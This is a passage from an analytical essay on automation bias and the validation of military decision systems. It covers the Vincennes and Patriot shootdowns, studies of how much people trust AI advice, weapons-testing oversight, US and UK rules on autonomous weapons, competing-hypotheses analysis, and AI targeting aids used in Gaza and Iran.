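The Mode II reading probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the area from which his equipment accepted signals did not move with it. For almost 90 seconds, the equipment was still accepting signals from Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reading. The operator announced that the airliner was an F-14, and the air defence team was convinced of this from then on.

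A petty officer then began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", a severe form of confirmation bias in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit what he already expects. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he confused altitude with range. The range was falling as the aircraft approached, so if he read it out as altitude, he would have reported a descent.

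The senior air defence officer passed the report to the captain without checking the console in front of him. He testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Three other members of the team also believed the aircraft was descending, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that it was not clear they had reached that view independently. If they had heard it over the same headset circuit, treating their agreement as confirmation would be correlation neglect.

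The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. One thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was closing on the ship and had not answered its warnings. The American military was investigating itself and recommended no punishment, which is a reason to be cautious about its findings on blame, though the recorded altitudes do not depend on those findings.

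Some later accounts overstate the contrast with Patriot. The investigation does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and according to the chairman, the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. The altitude and signal data were right, but the large screens the captain watched could not show live altitude. Design therefore contributed to both disasters, and *Machine Failing* (2024) cites both in arguing that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

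### Neither more trust nor less

An order to trust the software less might have stopped the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado, but aboard the Vincennes it would have given the crew another reason to rely on each other's shouted reports. Both crews needed a quick check against separate evidence. On the Vincennes, the air defence officer could have read the aircraft's altitude off his console in a second or two. Checking was harder for a Patriot crew, which often had no second radar picture to compare with its own.

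*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis. The Army relied more on the system and treated automatic operation as normal, whereas Navy captains decide how much to automate in each situation and train their crews accordingly. The comparison suggests that an organisation can build automation bias into its routines, so that even a sceptical operator has little chance to intervene.

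The CSET report is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. Ships and batteries have different crews and missions, and shootdowns are too rare to compare rates. The Vincennes was also an Aegis ship. In December 2024, a month after CSET published the report, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both airmen ejected and survived.

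### Do people who know more about AI rely on it better?

If overtrust comes from ignorance of AI, armed forces could reduce it by teaching people about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one as friendly or enemy from its features. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

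Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about experience and familiarity. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% among people with the lowest scores, 25% among those with middling scores, and 16% among those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and well-informed people adjust their trust.

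However, the curve measures how often people switched, and switching is a mistake only if the advice is worse than their own judgement. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants identified an average of 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and has good reason to take it if she has heard that the adviser is well tested. Few participants were at the top of the curve, too. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

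Horowitz and Kahn's later study with Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers much less often. The summary tables put the rates at 14% for the cadets and 23% for the comparison group, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. This difference weakens Horowitz and Kahn's earlier defence of using the public, which was that junior personnel do this kind of task and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently.

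Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and they suggest military education as a possible cause. But the cadets had also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. A more convincing sign of calibration is that cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% and 4.6%), while the matched public hardly distinguished between them. Even this comparison is limited, because the cadets were volunteers, all at an American academy, and no participant in either group faced a real threat. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

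### Testing the crew along with the weapon

Armed forces test a new weapon in two main ways. In developmental tests, engineers check whether it meets its technical specification. In operational tests, people from ordinary units use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. Operational tests can reveal automation bias, confusing displays and orders that do not do what an officer expects. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, oversees these tests for major weapons and reports on them independently of the services that want to buy the weapons. DOT&E's account of Patriot for 2013, for instance, lists four developmental flight tests and a trial with users that took about eight months.

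Flight tests are too few to measure rare errors. If a missile succeeds in four flights out of four, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). To show that a battery wrongly fires at fewer than one friendly sortie in 20,000, testers would need to watch about 60,000 sorties without a mistake, more than the allies flew over Iraq that month. Simulators can present many more targets, including friendly aircraft, but they include only the sources of confusion that somebody thought to program.

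Testers can still learn a lot about the crew by surprising it. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that the same kinds of error recurred in later operational tests, especially when something unexpected happened. In 2017 he blamed training that was still too short and relied too much on rote drills, and a personnel system that moved people on before they became expert. This may not describe today's crews, but it suggests that a useful trial would include false tracks and friendly aircraft with broken transponders. It would also include correct alerts, since a crew that hesitates over everything will let real missiles through.

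In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work elsewhere and the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own operational tests, but a service that has spent a decade on a weapon has an interest in a good result, much as JPMorgan's traders had an interest in a low risk estimate. DOT&E now has about half as many people to challenge that result. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also listed testing and certification among the obstacles to fielding AI quickly.

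### Rules on who may fire

Commanders can also limit what a system or its crew may do. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistake much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively put Patriot out of action, and that the allies were lucky Iraq fired no more missiles.

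The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin still cite in May 2026, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before a military service develops them and again before it fields them. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

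Operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review. This exemption probably covers Patriot's automatic mode. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, but the system must still go through legal review. The new American banking guidance similarly lets a bank use an unvalidated model for an urgent business need.

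In a legal review, lawyers decide whether using a weapon would break international law, for example because nobody can aim it at a specific military target. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, including Britain, to conduct these reviews. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews under its own rules. To judge whether a system can distinguish soldiers from civilians, the lawyers need testers to measure how often it confuses the two.

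British rules cover more kinds of software. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including programs that only advise people. It requires organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, assess ethical risks, and test systems throughout their use. Like the reporting standards in medicine, these are rules about process, and they set no maximum error rate for a system.

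Neither country's rules guarantee that the human in charge does anything useful. Hawley says that developers and users of air defence systems have often claimed "positive human control" when this meant little more than a person sitting at the console. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts usually have longer to think than an air defence crew. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses for them and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Like the instruction to consider the opposite, the method gives people a specific task instead of a general warning about bias. An analyst lists all the plausible explanations, then takes each piece of evidence in turn and marks which explanations it fits. She sets aside evidence that fits them all, and favours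 the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. The table applies the method to Flight 655.

| Evidence | Attacking fighter | Airliner on a normal flight |
|---|---|---|
| Took off from a shared airfield | Fits | Fits |
| Flew towards the ship | Fits | Fits, because the ship was near its route |
| Did not answer radio warnings | Fits | Fits, because a busy pilot may not monitor the emergency channel |
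| One Mode II signal | Fits | Does not fit, unless another aircraft sent it |
| Climbed steadily | Hard to explain | Fits |

The evidence in the first three rows sounded alarming aboard the Vincennes but did little to show whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter. The evidence in the last two rows could help tell them apart, and both items were reason to check the equipment again. Nobody could have filled in this table in the four minutes the captain had, and anyone who fills it in today already knows the aircraft was an airliner. A training exercise could still teach crews in advance which signs distinguish an airliner from a fighter.

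An analyst who uses the method and counts contradictions may give a weak one the same weight as a strong one, although under Bayes' rule the strong one should count for more. The method also does not prevent correlation neglect, because a wrong computer output that goes into several reports can fill several rows.

Tests of the method have had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), by Paul Lehner and colleagues, reports a small experiment in which the method reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, describes a test of 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had recently learned the method, on a problem with a known answer. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but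 their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the others'. A related paper by Dhami and colleagues (2019) reports that the trained analysts did not follow all the steps, so the results may reflect how people use the method more than how well it could work.

A statistical correction did much better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, and the average error fell by 61%. An agency could do this without changing how its analysts think. But averaging removes only the mistakes that analysts do not share, so it would not help if they had all relied on the same faulty system.

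### Targeting aids in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets as well as to track them. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

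Outsiders cannot settle this dispute with the published evidence. Citing later press coverage, Kahn and colleagues think the report that checks lasted seconds is probably wrong. They attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the main danger came from the commanders' rules rather than from analysts hurriedly deferring to the system.

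+972's sources also said that intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct, after which the army approved wide use. If this is accurate, the check was better than none, but the staff compared Lavender's output with their own reading of intelligence. Where the staff and Lavender relied on the same phone records or the same definition of a militant, they could agree and both be wrong. Even at 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 people wrongly marked.

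The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff find targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which 20 people using it performed about as well as a targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. They also cite reporting that American forces used it extensively in the war against Iran, where it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They write that commanders still decide whether to strike. These figures measure speed and staffing, but not how many of the targets were wrong. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, so a program that only recommends targets to a person can fall outside its reviews.

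### Why military systems are the hardest to validate

Military targeting is an extreme case of the selective labels problem, in which decisions affect which outcomes can be observed. No physical test can show whether a suspected militant is one. After a strike, the witnesses may be dead and the enemy may hold the site, so the attacking force may know only what it believed beforehand. It also learns little about people it chose not to attack, unless they later reveal themselves as militants.

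A drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 is an example, though no one has attributed it to AI. American analysts followed a white car for hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb, and the strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike righteous. The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists visited the house, spoke to the family and traced the driver's day as an aid worker. If reporters had been unable to reach the site, the military might have recorded the strike as a success. The Air Force's inspector general named confirmation bias among the causes and recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge their conclusions.

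A system with a good track record can quickly become unreliable because, unlike patients assessed by a sepsis model, an enemy who learns what the system looks for will try to deceive it by changing his behaviour or imitating something harmless. External validation therefore has to include people who are trying to defeat the system, and testers have to repeat it as tactics change.

Armed forces have good reason to keep test results secret, because a published list of a missile system's blind spots would help anyone planning to attack it. The Defense Science Board released only a short summary of its Patriot findings and kept the full report classified. But secrecy rules out the kind of outside check that exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model. Only people with security clearances can challenge a classified test, so their independence matters more than it would in a hospital. Allies also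 have an interest in the results, since two of the three airmen Patriot killed were British.
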